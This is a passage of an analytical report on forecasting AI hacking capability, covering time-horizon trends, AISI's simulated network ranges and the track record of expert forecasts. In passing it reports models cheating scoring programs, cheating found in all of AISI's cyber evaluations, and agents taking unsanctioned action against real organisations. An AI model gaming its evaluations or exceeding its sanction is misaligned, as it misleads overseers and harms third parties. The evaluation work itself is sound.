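2. Time human experts. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt the tasks, typically about four attempts per task, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times.
3. Run the model on each task six times, and check for runs in which it cheated the scoring program.
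4. Fit a curve for the model's chance of success against the human time.

The curve has the same S-shape as the one behind Epoch's index:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−b(log2 h − log2 t)))

Here t is the time a human needs for the task, h is the model's 50% horizon, and b controls how quickly the model's success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is 50%.

The same curve gives the 80% horizon. Setting P to 0.8 makes the exponential term 0.25, so b(log2 h − log2 t) must equal ln 4, which is 1.386. Rearranging gives:

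80% horizon = h × 2^(−1.386/b)

If a model has a 50% horizon of three hours and b is 0.6 (an invented value), its 80% horizon is only 36 minutes. It would also have a 23% chance of completing a 12-hour task, so an attacker who can tolerate some failures may get much more from the model than its horizon suggests. However, on tasks about as long as GPT-5's horizon, METR found that the model always succeeded on roughly a third and always failed on another third, so more attempts would help only with the rest.

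The last step is to fit a straight line to log2 h for the best models, plotted against their release dates. If the line rises by s a month, the horizon doubles every 1/s months. As a rough example, GPT-4, released in March 2023, had a horizon of about four minutes, and GPT-5, released in August 2025, had one of two hours and 17 minutes. This is 5.1 doublings in 29 months, or one every 5.7 months.

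The exponential growth in time horizons is a finding, not an assumption built into METR's method. Nguyen and Fithian point out that METR estimates the horizons without using release dates. The name "time horizon" causes confusion because it refers to the difficulty of the task, not how long the model works. AI agents are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete successfully.

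### AISI's doubling times for hacking

AISI applied the method to its narrow cyber suite, a set of self-contained hacking tasks, and described the design in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026). In each task the model must find and exploit a weakness, for instance in a website or in a program whose workings it has to reconstruct. AISI uses the 80% horizon and limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. The longest task takes a human expert 12 hours.

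In November 2025 AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every eight months. In February 2026 it revised the figure to 4.7 months for the period since late 2024, when reasoning models appeared. It then tested Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which were well above both trends.

AISI put the 80% horizon of Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, at 16 minutes. At one doubling every 4.7 months, the horizon would have reached roughly 40 to 50 minutes by April or May 2026. Yet Mythos Preview solved all six of the tasks that take experts eight hours or more, on every attempt. Sonnet 4.5 may not have been the best model of its time, so the starting point could be too low, but even quadrupling it would raise the projection to only about three hours.

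AISI had checked whether its February estimate depended on any one model. When it left out each model in turn, the doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. This check used only existing models, so it could not show whether the next one would follow the same trend.

AISI did not know whether the two models were a one-off departure from the trend or the start of a faster one, and it does not appear to have published a new doubling time since. In July it still used the narrow suite to compare open-weight models with the frontier, since weaker models score below the suite's maximum. For the strongest models, it switched to simulated networks. In December 2026 it called the rate of progress since April "striking" and saw no evidence that the acceleration would slow, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026).

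### Do other measurements agree?

Peters (2025), in *AI Task Length Horizons in Offensive Cybersecurity*, applied METR's method to hacking in mid-2025. He used five benchmarks with tasks that take experts between half a second and 25 hours. He found that models' 50% horizon, the task length at which they succeed half the time, doubled about every five months. The best models at the time had a horizon of only six minutes.

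Peters was open about the flaws in this work. Each model had one attempt at each task, and he relied heavily on AI assistance to estimate the human times. All the data on longer tasks came from capture-the-flag competitions, some of which provided the time of the first team to solve a puzzle, which is shorter than a typical team's time. When a reader raised this, he agreed that it could be a large part of why his horizons were so much shorter than METR's.

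A newer study by Lyptus Research, an Australian non-profit, used 291 tasks and ten professional security experts. It found a doubling time of 9.8 months since 2019 and 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex had 50% horizons of about three hours. Peters told his funders in *3 months career transition into ai safety research software engineering* that his grant-funded work led to the founding of Lyptus, so the two studies are not independent.

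A comparison of the two studies shows that their absolute time horizons mean little. The horizon rose from six minutes in mid-2025 to three hours in February 2026, almost five doublings in about eight months. Neither study found growth anywhere near that fast. At Peters's own rate, the six minutes would have become about 18. Most of the increase must come from differences in the tasks and human completion times, so forecasters should never apply one study's trend to a horizon from another.

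METR's series covers software tasks more broadly. Its first paper found a doubling time of about seven months since 2019 and suggested that growth may have been faster since 2024. AISI calculated from METR's later data that the 80% horizon had doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024, or every four months with Mythos Preview included. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied the method to other fields, such as self-driving and computer use, using less robust data. It found similar exponential trends, although the horizons differed widely. This gives some support to the idea that growth rates carry over from one field to another, even though horizons do not.

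All these series rise exponentially, and most of the recent ones double every four to six months. This is decent evidence that models' hacking skill has been growing quickly, but much weaker evidence for when it will reach a particular level, as a worked example shows.

### From a three-hour task to a forty-hour task

Suppose the best models have a horizon of three hours, as Lyptus found for models released on 5 February 2026, and a government wants to know when they will reach 40 hours, a skilled person's working week. The horizon must grow 13.3-fold (40/3), which takes 3.74 doublings (log2 13.3). The table applies each published rate to the same three-hour starting point.

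| Series | Doubling time (months) | Months from 3 to 40 hours | Date reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lyptus, hacking since 2019 | 9.8 | 36.6 | February 2029 |
| AISI, hacking, November 2025 estimate | 8 | 29.9 | August 2028 |
| METR's first paper, software since 2019 | 7 | 26.2 | April 2028 |
| Lyptus, hacking since 2024 | 5.7 | 21.3 | November 2027 |
| Peters, hacking, mid-2025 estimate | 5 | 18.7 | August 2027 |
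| AISI, hacking, February 2026 estimate | 4.7 | 17.6 | July 2027 |
| METR's data since late 2024, as AISI calculated | 4.2 | 15.7 | May 2027 |

Within three months, AISI revised its estimate of the doubling time from 8 months to 4.7, which moved the forecast date about a year earlier. The error in a forecast date is the error in the doubling time multiplied by the number of doublings still to come. Here, that is 3.3 months times 3.74 doublings, or about 12 months. A forecast of one doubling would have moved by only 3.3 months, so these trends are much more reliable for the next few months than for the next few years.

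The example is only an illustration, and Mythos Preview has already passed its starting point. It also applies AISI's doubling rates for the 80% horizon to a 50% horizon. This should introduce little error, because the 80% horizon is a fixed fraction of h as long as b stays the same, so both horizons double at the same rate. In November 2025, AISI found a doubling time of eight months for both.

Much of the spread in the table comes from the choice of fitting window. Lyptus's two rates use the same data but different starting years, and they give dates 15 months apart. A long window contains more models, but using it means assuming that progress has followed a single trend since 2019. A short window reflects current training methods but contains only a few models, and the analyst has usually chosen its starting point after seeing the curve bend. Neither choice is neutral, so a forecaster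 should publish both dates.

Leaving out models can also bias the trend line. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a paper on the economics of software, extends METR's trend to tasks of 8, 40 and 167 hours. It omits every model with a 50% horizon above 16 hours because METR considers such measurements unreliable. This is defensible, but it excludes models because their results were high. If progress has sped up, a line fitted to the remaining models will be too flat and will predict dates that are too late. The paper also checks its trend by fitting it only to models released before a certain date and comparing the predictions with later models' results, a good test that more forecasters should copy.

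### How good are the human times?

The method requires knowing how long people take to complete the tasks, but often nobody has measured this. According to Nguyen and Fithian, METR lacks valid measurements for 29% of its tasks and uses expert estimates instead. AISI timed people on just over a third of its tasks and estimated the rest.

Some of these errors don't affect the trend's growth rate. If every human time were twice as long as it should be, every horizon would also double, but the growth rate would stay the same. METR suspects an error of this kind, because the people it pays know less about a task's background than a professional doing the same work in their job. The growth rate would be distorted if the proportional error differed between short and long tasks, because models progress from short tasks to long ones as they improve.

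Nguyen and Fithian found something similar in METR's data. They estimated how a task's difficulty for an AI rises with the time it takes a person, without assuming that each doubling of that time adds the same amount of difficulty. The relationship was close to a straight line in most places but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so a task that takes a person half an hour is hardly more difficult for an AI than one that takes a few minutes. A model's horizon can therefore rise from 3 to 30 minutes with little improvement, while another tenfold increase, from 30 minutes to five hours, requires a great deal of improvement.

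Some of the apparent acceleration in cyber horizons could come from models passing through the flat stretch, since Peters's six minutes and Sonnet 4.5's 16 minutes are both inside it. But nobody seems to have checked whether hacking tasks have such a stretch, and it cannot explain Mythos Preview's results on tasks of eight hours or more. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that METR's horizons have grown exponentially.

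The choice of tasks appears to matter less for METR's series. METR enlarged its task suite in January 2026 and remeasured 14 models. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that most of the new horizons were within the earlier confidence intervals.

### Too few long tasks

Only six tasks in AISI's narrow suite take eight hours or more, and AISI has few human timings for them. A model that could solve only 61% of all hacking tasks of that length would still have a 5% chance of solving all six in a random sample. Mythos Preview's perfect record on these six tasks is therefore strong evidence of a large improvement but weak evidence of 80% reliability on long tasks in general.

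The formula also fails when a model solves every task. Estimating h requires some failures, because the curve has to fall somewhere. Without them, any very large value of h fits the results well. This saturation explains why AISI's error bars for Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 extend so far upwards. METR had the same problem when it added an early version of Mythos Preview to its chart on 8 May 2026, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. According to Nguyen and Fithian, METR's chart ends there.

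The models became too good for both main tests to measure just when governments most wanted to know whether Mythos was part of a faster trend. Longer tasks would help, but timing four experts on a 40-hour task takes 160 hours of skilled work before any model attempts it. Models may also pass the new tasks soon after researchers finish making them.

### The size of the token budget

A horizon also depends on how much text the model may read and write. When Lyptus raised GPT-5.3 Codex's budget from two million to ten million tokens, the model's 50% horizon grew from 3.1 to 10.5 hours. That is 1.76 doublings, or ten months of progress at Lyptus's recent rate. In the worked example, starting at 10.5 hours with AISI's 4.7-month doubling time moves the forecast date for a 40-hour horizon from July 2027 to November 2026.

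AISI keeps its token budget at 2.5 million so that it can compare models over time. Without the limit, success rates are too high to calculate horizons. The fixed budget makes sense for measuring a trend, but the result doesn't show what an attacker could achieve. In simulated network attacks, AISI found that going from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59% with no sign of levelling off, and the operator needed no special skill. Newer models benefited more from extra tokens, so a fixed budget probably understates the rate of progress for someone who can pay for more.

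### From puzzles to real operations

Hacking benchmarks mostly consist of separate puzzles, while a real intrusion is a sequence of connected steps in an unfamiliar network, where a mistake may alert the defenders. A high benchmark score therefore does not guarantee that a model can carry out an intrusion. In Irregular's *Model Evaluation*, GPT-5.2-Codex did well on isolated technical tasks but completed none of the scenarios that required it to chain techniques into a multi-stage attack. METR has also found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole result than when a program scores it.

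More recent models have narrowed this gap in simulated networks, but even the hardest simulations leave out much of what an attacker would face. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that in AISI's December test, no human or AI defenders responded to the attack and the models' safeguards were switched off. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre cautioned that the test did not prove a model could evade a capable security team.

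RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* notes that tests of attack alone leave out any help AI gives defenders. If models find and fix flaws as quickly as they exploit them, a longer time horizon need not lead to more successful break-ins.

On the other hand, a horizon describes a model working alone. A human attacker can choose the target, divide the work into short tasks and step in when the model gets stuck, so a model with a short horizon may already be dangerous when a skilled attacker uses it. AISI did not measure this kind of human help in its December test. A 40-hour horizon is thus neither necessary nor sufficient for serious harm. Horizons are useful to a government as a sign of how fast the technical part of an attacker's work is getting easier.

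### What slower growth in compute would do

All the dates in the table depend on the trend continuing. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) examines what would happen to METR's trend if developers could no longer increase their computing power as quickly.

1. A model's horizon depends on its training compute multiplied by the quality of the algorithms, since better algorithms get more out of each operation.
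2. Better algorithms come from experiments, which also need compute. New ideas get harder to find, so a steady rate of improvement requires steadily growing experiments.
3. Horizons and compute both grew at roughly constant rates from 2019 to 2025. If training and experiments each take a constant share of the compute, this can hold only if the two growth rates are proportional.

The result is a simple rule:

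future horizon growth = future compute growth × (past horizon growth / past compute growth)

If the growth rate of compute halves, the growth rate of the horizon halves too, and the doubling time becomes twice as long.

Whitfill and colleagues tested part of this on two families of open-weight models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models within each family share algorithms but differ in compute. The logarithm of the horizon rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of compute, and ten times the compute gave a horizon about 2.8 times as long. The trend flattened slightly at the top. Whitfill and colleagues do not consider two families decisive evidence.

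They then applied the rule to OpenAI's own projection of its spending, in which growth in compute slows from about 2028. A 50% horizon of one month would arrive in 2033 instead of 2029, and a one-month horizon at 80% reliability would be delayed by seven years. Later milestones are delayed more because more of the progress toward them happens after the slowdown begins. If the flattening they saw in the test is real, the delays are longer, and a one-week horizon would be delayed by seven years instead of two.

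The rule allows for little progress without more compute. Whitfill and colleagues explicitly exclude the possibility that AI systems speed up AI research so much that compute is no longer the bottleneck. Accounting for human researchers makes little difference, since halving compute growth then reduces horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%.

The speed-up since 2024 is a more serious objection. If METR's doubling time fell from seven months to about four, then under the rule compute must also have grown much faster. Reasoning models are at least as likely an explanation, and forecasters could not use the rule to predict another such change in method.

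The rule can still give a rough sense of how much a slowdown in compute would matter. If AI developers reached the limit of their share of the world's chips, compute would grow about 2.25-fold a year instead of 3.4-fold, on the figures that Kumar and Manning used. That would cut its exponential growth rate by a third and lengthen AISI's doubling time from 4.7 months to 7.1. Had this happened in February 2026, the horizon would have taken 26.5 months to grow from 3 to 40 hours, instead of 17.6. But OpenAI's projection puts the slowdown at about 2028, and with a doubling time of 4.7 months the horizon would already have reached 40 hours in summer 2027.

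## Simulated network attacks and how long each test stayed unsolved

Time horizons are measured on separate tasks, so they don't show whether a model can complete a whole attack. AISI studies this with cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks where a model can attempt every stage of an attack without touching a real system. In 2026 it published results on three ranges, and by December models had solved all three.

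### From puzzles to ranges

AISI started with capture-the-flag puzzles because it often has only a short time with a model before release, and a program can score a puzzle at once by checking whether the model found the hidden text. Ghanem (2025), in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, explained why the institute wanted something closer to a real intrusion. People post solutions to public puzzles online, where a model may have read them. Most puzzles use only Linux, while company networks also run Windows. The few machines in a puzzle can usually all reach each other, so the player has little to explore and few false trails to follow. Hardly any puzzles include monitoring, although Ghanem would probably have wanted to check first whether a model could avoid detection.

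By April 2026 the puzzles were also becoming too easy. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model solved expert-level puzzles 73% of the time. No model had solved any of them before April 2025.

AISI builds a range by running many virtual machines, which are simulated computers with their own operating systems, on a few powerful servers. Firewalls divide the machines into separate zones. The designers place information around the network so that what an attacker learns in one zone is useful in another. They also define success, which may be control of the network or an effect on a piece of equipment. The model then receives a goal, a starting point and a token budget.

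In AISI's ranges, the model normally starts inside the network, so the results measure what it can do after a break-in and give little evidence of whether it could break in.

AISI divides the attack route into steps and counts how many the model completes, because a pass or fail result would give little information about models that get halfway. Researchers can also review the record of a run, with help from automatic graders, to find where the model got stuck.

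Good ranges are scarce. Ghanem suspected that the people with the skills to build them are busy defending real networks, which he thought was probably a good thing. Many existing ranges were designed to train people and gave the player only a narrow choice of actions.

### The Last Ones

AISI's best-known range, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a company network, from initial reconnaissance to complete takeover. Some sources give 14 hours as the time a human expert would need, but AISI's report on Mythos Preview and a later post both give about 20, which is the better figure to use. It is an estimate, and nobody appears to have timed a person on the whole range. The gap matters little for forecasting because it is only half a doubling.

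The table shows the results that AISI reported in spring 2026. Each model had ten attempts with up to 100 million tokens.

| Model | Reported | Attempts that reached the end |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | April | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 30 April | 2 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5, later figure | May | 3 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | May | 6 of 10 |

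The first figure for GPT-5.5 comes from Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026), and the May figures from AISI.

Ten attempts are too few to rank models with such similar results. Two models that both succeed 45% of the time would differ by three or more successes in about a quarter of such comparisons. The improvement from three successes to six could be luck, and the difference between GPT-5.5's two results is too small to be meaningful. The change from no model finishing to two models finishing within a month is much harder to attribute to luck.

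Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average and Mythos Preview completed 22. But three complete runs accounted for 96 of Mythos Preview's roughly 220 steps, so its seven failed runs averaged only about 18. When Mythos Preview failed, it got little further than Opus 4.6 usually did, but unlike Opus 4.6, it sometimes got past the difficult part and completed all the remaining steps.

A careful forecaster could have predicted this from the step counts. If we again assume that every step has the same chance of success and that the first failure ends the run, an average of 16 steps out of 32 implies about a 95% chance of success at each step and a 21% chance of finishing. Opus 4.6 finished less often than that, probably because some steps are much harder than others. Still, a model that reliably gets halfway through a long chain needs only a small improvement to reach the end sometimes. Under the same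 assumptions, a 96.3% chance of success at each step gives a 30% chance of finishing, and 98.4% gives a 60% chance.

### Cooling Tower

Cooling Tower simulates an attack on an industrial control system, the kind of equipment that runs factories and power plants. It has only seven steps, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, but it stayed unsolved slightly longer than The Last Ones, so the number of steps is a poor guide to difficulty.

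In April, Mythos Preview failed a simulated attack on a network that included industrial equipment. It got stuck in the part of the range made up of ordinary office computers, so AISI did not conclude that the model was bad at attacking industrial equipment. In May, a newer version of Mythos Preview solved the range in three of ten attempts.

That newer version was a later checkpoint, a copy of the model saved after more training. Anthropic had not announced a new model. AISI concluded that a notable jump in capability does not always require a new release. This is a problem for forecasts that use release dates, such as the trend lines in Epoch's index, and for a government that tests a model only once, since results from a test in March may not apply to the model that customers receive in June.

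### Why a fixed token budget gives a lower bound

The gain of up to 59% from a tenfold larger token budget came from AISI's study of seven models on the two older ranges. To see what this implies for a single score, let T be the number of tokens a model would need to succeed in a particular run, with T infinite if it would never succeed. For a token budget B:

measured success rate = P(T ≤ B)

Raising the budget B can turn a failed run into a success but cannot undo a success reached earlier in the run, so the success rate never falls as B grows. Unless the rate has stopped rising, a score at one budget is a lower bound on what the model can do with a larger one.

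Until late 2025, larger token budgets made little difference. Older models could not stay on task for long, so extra tokens mostly added cost. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes how this changed with models released in November 2025. AISI and Irregular gave models far larger budgets than usual and found that newer ones used them effectively. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

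In these tests, each doubling of the token budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with two million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million, which is about five points for each of 4.6 doublings. The average run with a 50-million-token limit cost only about $10, and the most expensive cost less than $60.

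A low token limit cuts off the longest tasks first, and these most closely resemble a real intrusion. AISI's *More compute, more capability* found that the tokens a model needs for a task rise roughly in line with the time a skilled person needs. The fitted exponent is between 0.7 and 1.0, so a task that takes a person ten times as long needs about five to ten times the tokens.

No model completed The Last Ones range with fewer than 30 million tokens. If AISI had stopped every run at 10 million, it would have reported in April that no model could complete it, and a minister would have seen no sign of change.

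AISI's time horizons also grow with the token budget, as Lyptus's did. For the strongest models in AISI's analysis, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthened the 80% horizon from about two hours to 14. That figure is unrelated to the 14 hours that some accounts give for The Last Ones. The trend for models from the previous year was about 60% steeper at the larger budget.

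The argument for a lower bound holds only if the successes are genuine, and in July 2026 AISI reported finding cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations. With ten runs, luck can also push a score above the model's true success rate. The bound applies only to the range, not to a network with alert defenders.

### Zero Energy

After Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones, AISI concluded that ranges without defences would soon be too easy to show differences between the best models. Its next range, Zero Energy, took five months to build with help from SpecterOps, an American security company. AISI published the results on 1 December 2026.

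Zero Energy simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. Help Net Security describes separate zones for office work, administration and research. The defences include single sign-on, a special workstation for administrators, signed or encrypted internal traffic, and endpoint protection (software that monitors individual machines for signs of an attack). The model had to obtain a credential with administrator control of the research zone.

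Unlike the earlier ranges, Zero Energy had no planted route to the goal, and AISI gave the models no hints. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design and found no complete route, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*, which relies on another site's summary for this detail.

| Model | Released | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
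|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

An unrelated infrastructure problem cut short a twelfth run of GPT-6 Astra. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

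Both Astra models treated the range as a research problem, forming hypotheses about how the defences worked, running experiments and building their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour in its earlier ranges and took it as a sign that the models could solve unfamiliar problems without help.

The fall in cost overstates the gain in efficiency, because AISI used OpenAI's public prices and OpenAI had lowered them. OpenAI charges 20% less for most of GPT-6.2 Astra's tokens and 60% less for cached input (text the model has already processed). The price cut alone would have reduced the $429 cost to between $172 and $343, depending on how much of the bill was for cached input. It could explain anything from a third of the saving to almost all of it. The median time fell by nearly two-thirds, which is better evidence of a more efficient attacker.

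### How Zero Energy differed from a real network

The most serious flaw was a router configuration error that let the models reach protected internal systems from the start, without first taking over the machines on the outer edge of the network. AISI's design review had missed it. The models still had no login credentials, but Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, quotes the institute as saying that they began from "a position of assumed compromise". The range therefore did not test one of the stages AISI had built it to test.

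The endpoint protection ran automatically, but no security team responded to its alarms. The median attack lasted more than 15 hours, which might give an alert team time to disconnect machines or change passwords. That would be little help to a company whose network nobody monitors at night. Peter Haigh of the NCSC said such attacks would be detectable, but that detection helps only if defenders react in time.

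AISI had also turned off some Windows protections because they did not work well on its virtual machines. These included Credential Guard, which protects stored login secrets. The models were looking for a login secret, so this may have made the task easier, though it is impossible to say by how much. The software also lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards. The goal was narrow too, since an attacker who wants to steal research files or shut down a factory still has work to do after gaining administrator access.

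AISI switches off safeguards in its cyber tests to measure the most a model can do, so the results do not describe the public version of GPT-6.2 Astra.

The network was small and ran entirely on the company's own premises, while most organisations use cloud services to manage logins and security. It is hard to say whether this made the test easier or harder than attacking a real network. A real network has more machines to search and other kinds of defence, but it also has careless users and outdated systems, which Zero Energy lacked.

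The models were at a disadvantage because they had no internet access and no human partner to suggest a new approach when they were stuck. AISI had allowed internet access in earlier cyber tests, and in one of them agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. AISI thinks better tools, a larger budget or human guidance could have improved the results.

Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that, in separate tests, the model found previously unknown flaws in widely used software that GPT-5.6 Sol had missed. But it did not succeed against fully hardened targets, and its score for evading detection was almost the same as GPT-5.6 Sol's. Zero Energy did not test evasion, so an attacker's real progress may have been smaller than results on that range suggest.

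Despite these reservations, the result still supports a claim about progress. GPT-5.6 Sol apparently had the same head start and faced the same weakened defences, yet it failed every run, while its successor, GPT-6 Astra, solved every run it finished. The flaws in the test can make all the scores too high, but they do not easily explain this difference. GPT-6 Astra's success was also reliable. If its true success rate had been below 76%, it would have had less than a 5% chance of succeeding 11 times in a row.

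The result also suggests that an unrestricted model of this class that gets inside a small, unmonitored company network can probably take it over, even if the company has configured its systems with some care. Haigh thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some share of British company networks on their own. This is his expert judgement about how badly many organisations protect themselves, which the range did not measure.

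### AISI's missed expectation

Engadget reports that AISI predicted no model released in 2026 would solve Zero Energy. Diario TI reports almost the same prediction, but about public models. Henry de Zoete, the institute's chief executive, told The Guardian, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer." The reports are consistent enough to accept that AISI expected Zero Energy to stay unsolved for longer than it did, but none gives the date of the prediction or how confident AISI was in it.

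A range that no 2026 model could solve would have stayed unsolved until January 2027 or later. GPT-6 Astra reached its first customers on 3 September 2026, so the prediction was at least four months too slow. That is a large error for a forecast that probably looked no more than nine months ahead, since AISI still described hardened ranges as future work in April.

AISI's prediction was about the range it meant to build. The router error made the range it actually built easier, and a corrected version might have stayed unsolved for longer. AISI does not blame the error for the missed prediction. According to cursdeguvernare.ro's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy*, it said that cyber capabilities had advanced faster in 2026 than it had forecast, even though it had revised its forecasts upwards throughout the year.

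AISI's repeated upward revisions suggest that its forecasting method is too cautious. If the errors were random, some models would have fallen short of expectations and AISI would have revised some forecasts downwards. The Cybench forecast of February 2025 also underestimated the pace of progress. Two cases do not prove a general rule, but a government that relied on either forecast would have prepared too late.

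### What short-lived tests mean for forecasting

The table compares when AISI first published on each range with when it first reported a complete solution. The lifetimes of the two older ranges are approximate because AISI's blog shows only that the first post on them appeared between 19 February and 23 March 2026.

| Range | First published | First solution reported | Time unsolved in public |
|---|---|---|---|
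| The Last Ones | February or March 2026 | By 13 April 2026, Mythos Preview | About 3 to 8 weeks |
| Cooling Tower | February or March 2026 | May 2026, newer Mythos Preview | About 6 to 13 weeks |
| Zero Energy | 1 December 2026 | 1 December 2026, both Astra models | None |

These lifetimes make progress look somewhat faster than it was. AISI had used the older ranges privately before it wrote about them, and the models it tested on The Last Ones go back to GPT-4o, from May 2024. Versions of the same model were also the first to solve two of the three ranges, so the three lifetimes are not independent and provide very little data for a trend line.

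The building time is a more solid reason for concern. Zero Energy took five months to build, while on the stricter count of Epoch's records a clearly stronger model arrives about every three months. One or two such models will therefore appear while the next range is being built. If designers aim at the best current model, their test will probably be too easy by the time it is finished. So they need to forecast how good models will be when the range is ready before they can produce the evidence that forecasters want.

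A range that models either always fail or always solve also gives little warning. The Last Ones gave more warning because the average number of steps a model completed could rise before any model finished. Zero Energy had no planned route and so presumably no fixed list of steps to count. Omitting the route made the test more realistic, but the published results jump from no success to complete success. AISI could provide some of the missing information by reporting how far GPT-5.6 Sol got in its failed runs.

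Models that all solve a test can still differ in how long they take and how much they cost. Irregular proposes measuring cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. A forecaster could track this figure as later models attempt the Zero Energy range, correcting for changes in token prices. Cost also affects who could carry out an attack, since far more people can afford one that costs $168 than one that costs $100,000.

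AISI plans to strengthen the separation between zones in the next version of Zero Energy and to test models from two starting points, one outside the network and one inside. The two starting points should show whether getting in or taking over is now harder for a model. If AISI also publishes a prediction for each starting point before testing, with a probability and a date, outsiders can judge how far to trust its next forecast.

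## Forecasts by experts and developers, and how they turned out

AISI relied on judgement when it expected Zero Energy to outlast the models of 2026, as governments do when they consult expert panels or listen to developers' warnings. Forecasts based on judgement can cover things no benchmark measures, such as the cost of an attack, but they can be checked only if the forecasters stated them precisely.

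### How a judgement forecast works

A useful forecast starts with a question that will have a clear answer by a fixed date. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) asked people to predict the best score any AI would achieve on Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles, by 31 December 2025. The resolution rule counted only the benchmark's original 40 tasks, so later changes to Cybench could not affect the result.

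The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) regularly surveys AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", people with excellent records in earlier forecasting tournaments. In May and June 2026, it asked when the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports that the median expert gave a 25% chance by 2028, 50% by 2030 and 75% by 2034. Two days after the survey closed, the US issued an order that led Anthropic to disable its most advanced models. The order did not count because the question covered only initial public releases, and Anthropic had already released these models.

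Organisers then combine the answers, usually by taking the median, which a few extreme guesses barely affect. Wilson and Bash explain that the forecasting site Metaculus uses the median for yes-or-no questions and averages the forecasters' distributions for numerical ones. Individual errors partly cancel out when answers are combined, but an error that everyone shares remains. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) describes a panel of experts who estimated how much AI would help attackers, given its benchmark scores. One expert gave the same estimates for easy and hard benchmark tasks, and the paper cautions that all the experts might be far from the true value.

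Once the answer is known, a common way to score yes-or-no forecasts is the Brier score:

Brier score = average of (p − o)²

Here p is the forecast probability, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. The score rewards calibration, meaning that events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. It also rewards giving higher probabilities to events that happen, as *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) notes.

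### What forecasters expected of 2025

Binksmith and colleagues collected answers from 421 people between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025. They recruited mainly through a newsletter and social media, so the sample was not representative of experts. Most respondents had some experience in AI, though usually five years or less. They also tended to expect fast progress, and half thought that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people.

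Even so, forecasters underestimated progress in hacking. Their median forecast for Cybench at the end of 2025 was 62%, and the best score was 82%, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* On the S-shaped path used in the statistical forecast of February 2025, a forecast of 62% at the end of 2025 implies 82% about a year later, but models covered the distance in roughly half the time.

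The result is weaker if the winning score was Anthropic's own figure for Claude Opus 4.5, because that figure came from a subset of the 40 tasks. But even if Anthropic had left out four tasks and the model would have failed them all, its score on all 40 tasks would still have been 74%, well above the forecast.

Part of the error was the fault of the organisers, who told respondents that the best score so far was 35%. They did not know that the US government's AI safety institute had measured 45% for OpenAI's o1. If respondents had expected the same 27-point gain from the correct starting point, their median would have been 72%, and the error would have halved. Taking the median does not correct this kind of mistake, because every respondent was given the same wrong number.

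Epoch AI suggests two other reasons, based on the few dozen respondents who explained their answers. Some thought the puzzles looked hard and did not extrapolate the existing trend. Others expected developers to avoid publishing high hacking scores, which might attract scrutiny.

The statistical forecast of 66%, made at almost the same time, missed by about as much, so extrapolation alone would not have been enough. Agreement between methods is weak evidence of accuracy when both rely on the same out-of-date models, though a minister who had seen both forecasts would have found their closeness reassuring.

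Staff of the AI Futures Project, which is known for expecting rapid progress, did especially well on Cybench, and one finished 10th of 413 overall. But according to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, their worst results came from expecting too much progress on other benchmarks. Their success on Cybench may therefore reflect general optimism about AI progress more than insight into hacking.

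### The record of scored forecasts

The table includes two cyber questions from the 2025 survey and, for comparison, the survey's other resolved questions on benchmarks and OpenAI's risk ratings. It also includes the Metaculus question *Will an infrastructure disaster costing >$1B in a G20 country* (dschwarz and will_aldred, 2023), on whether people would widely attribute such a disaster to an AI cyberattack before 2025. The survey forecasts all date from November 2024 to January 2025.

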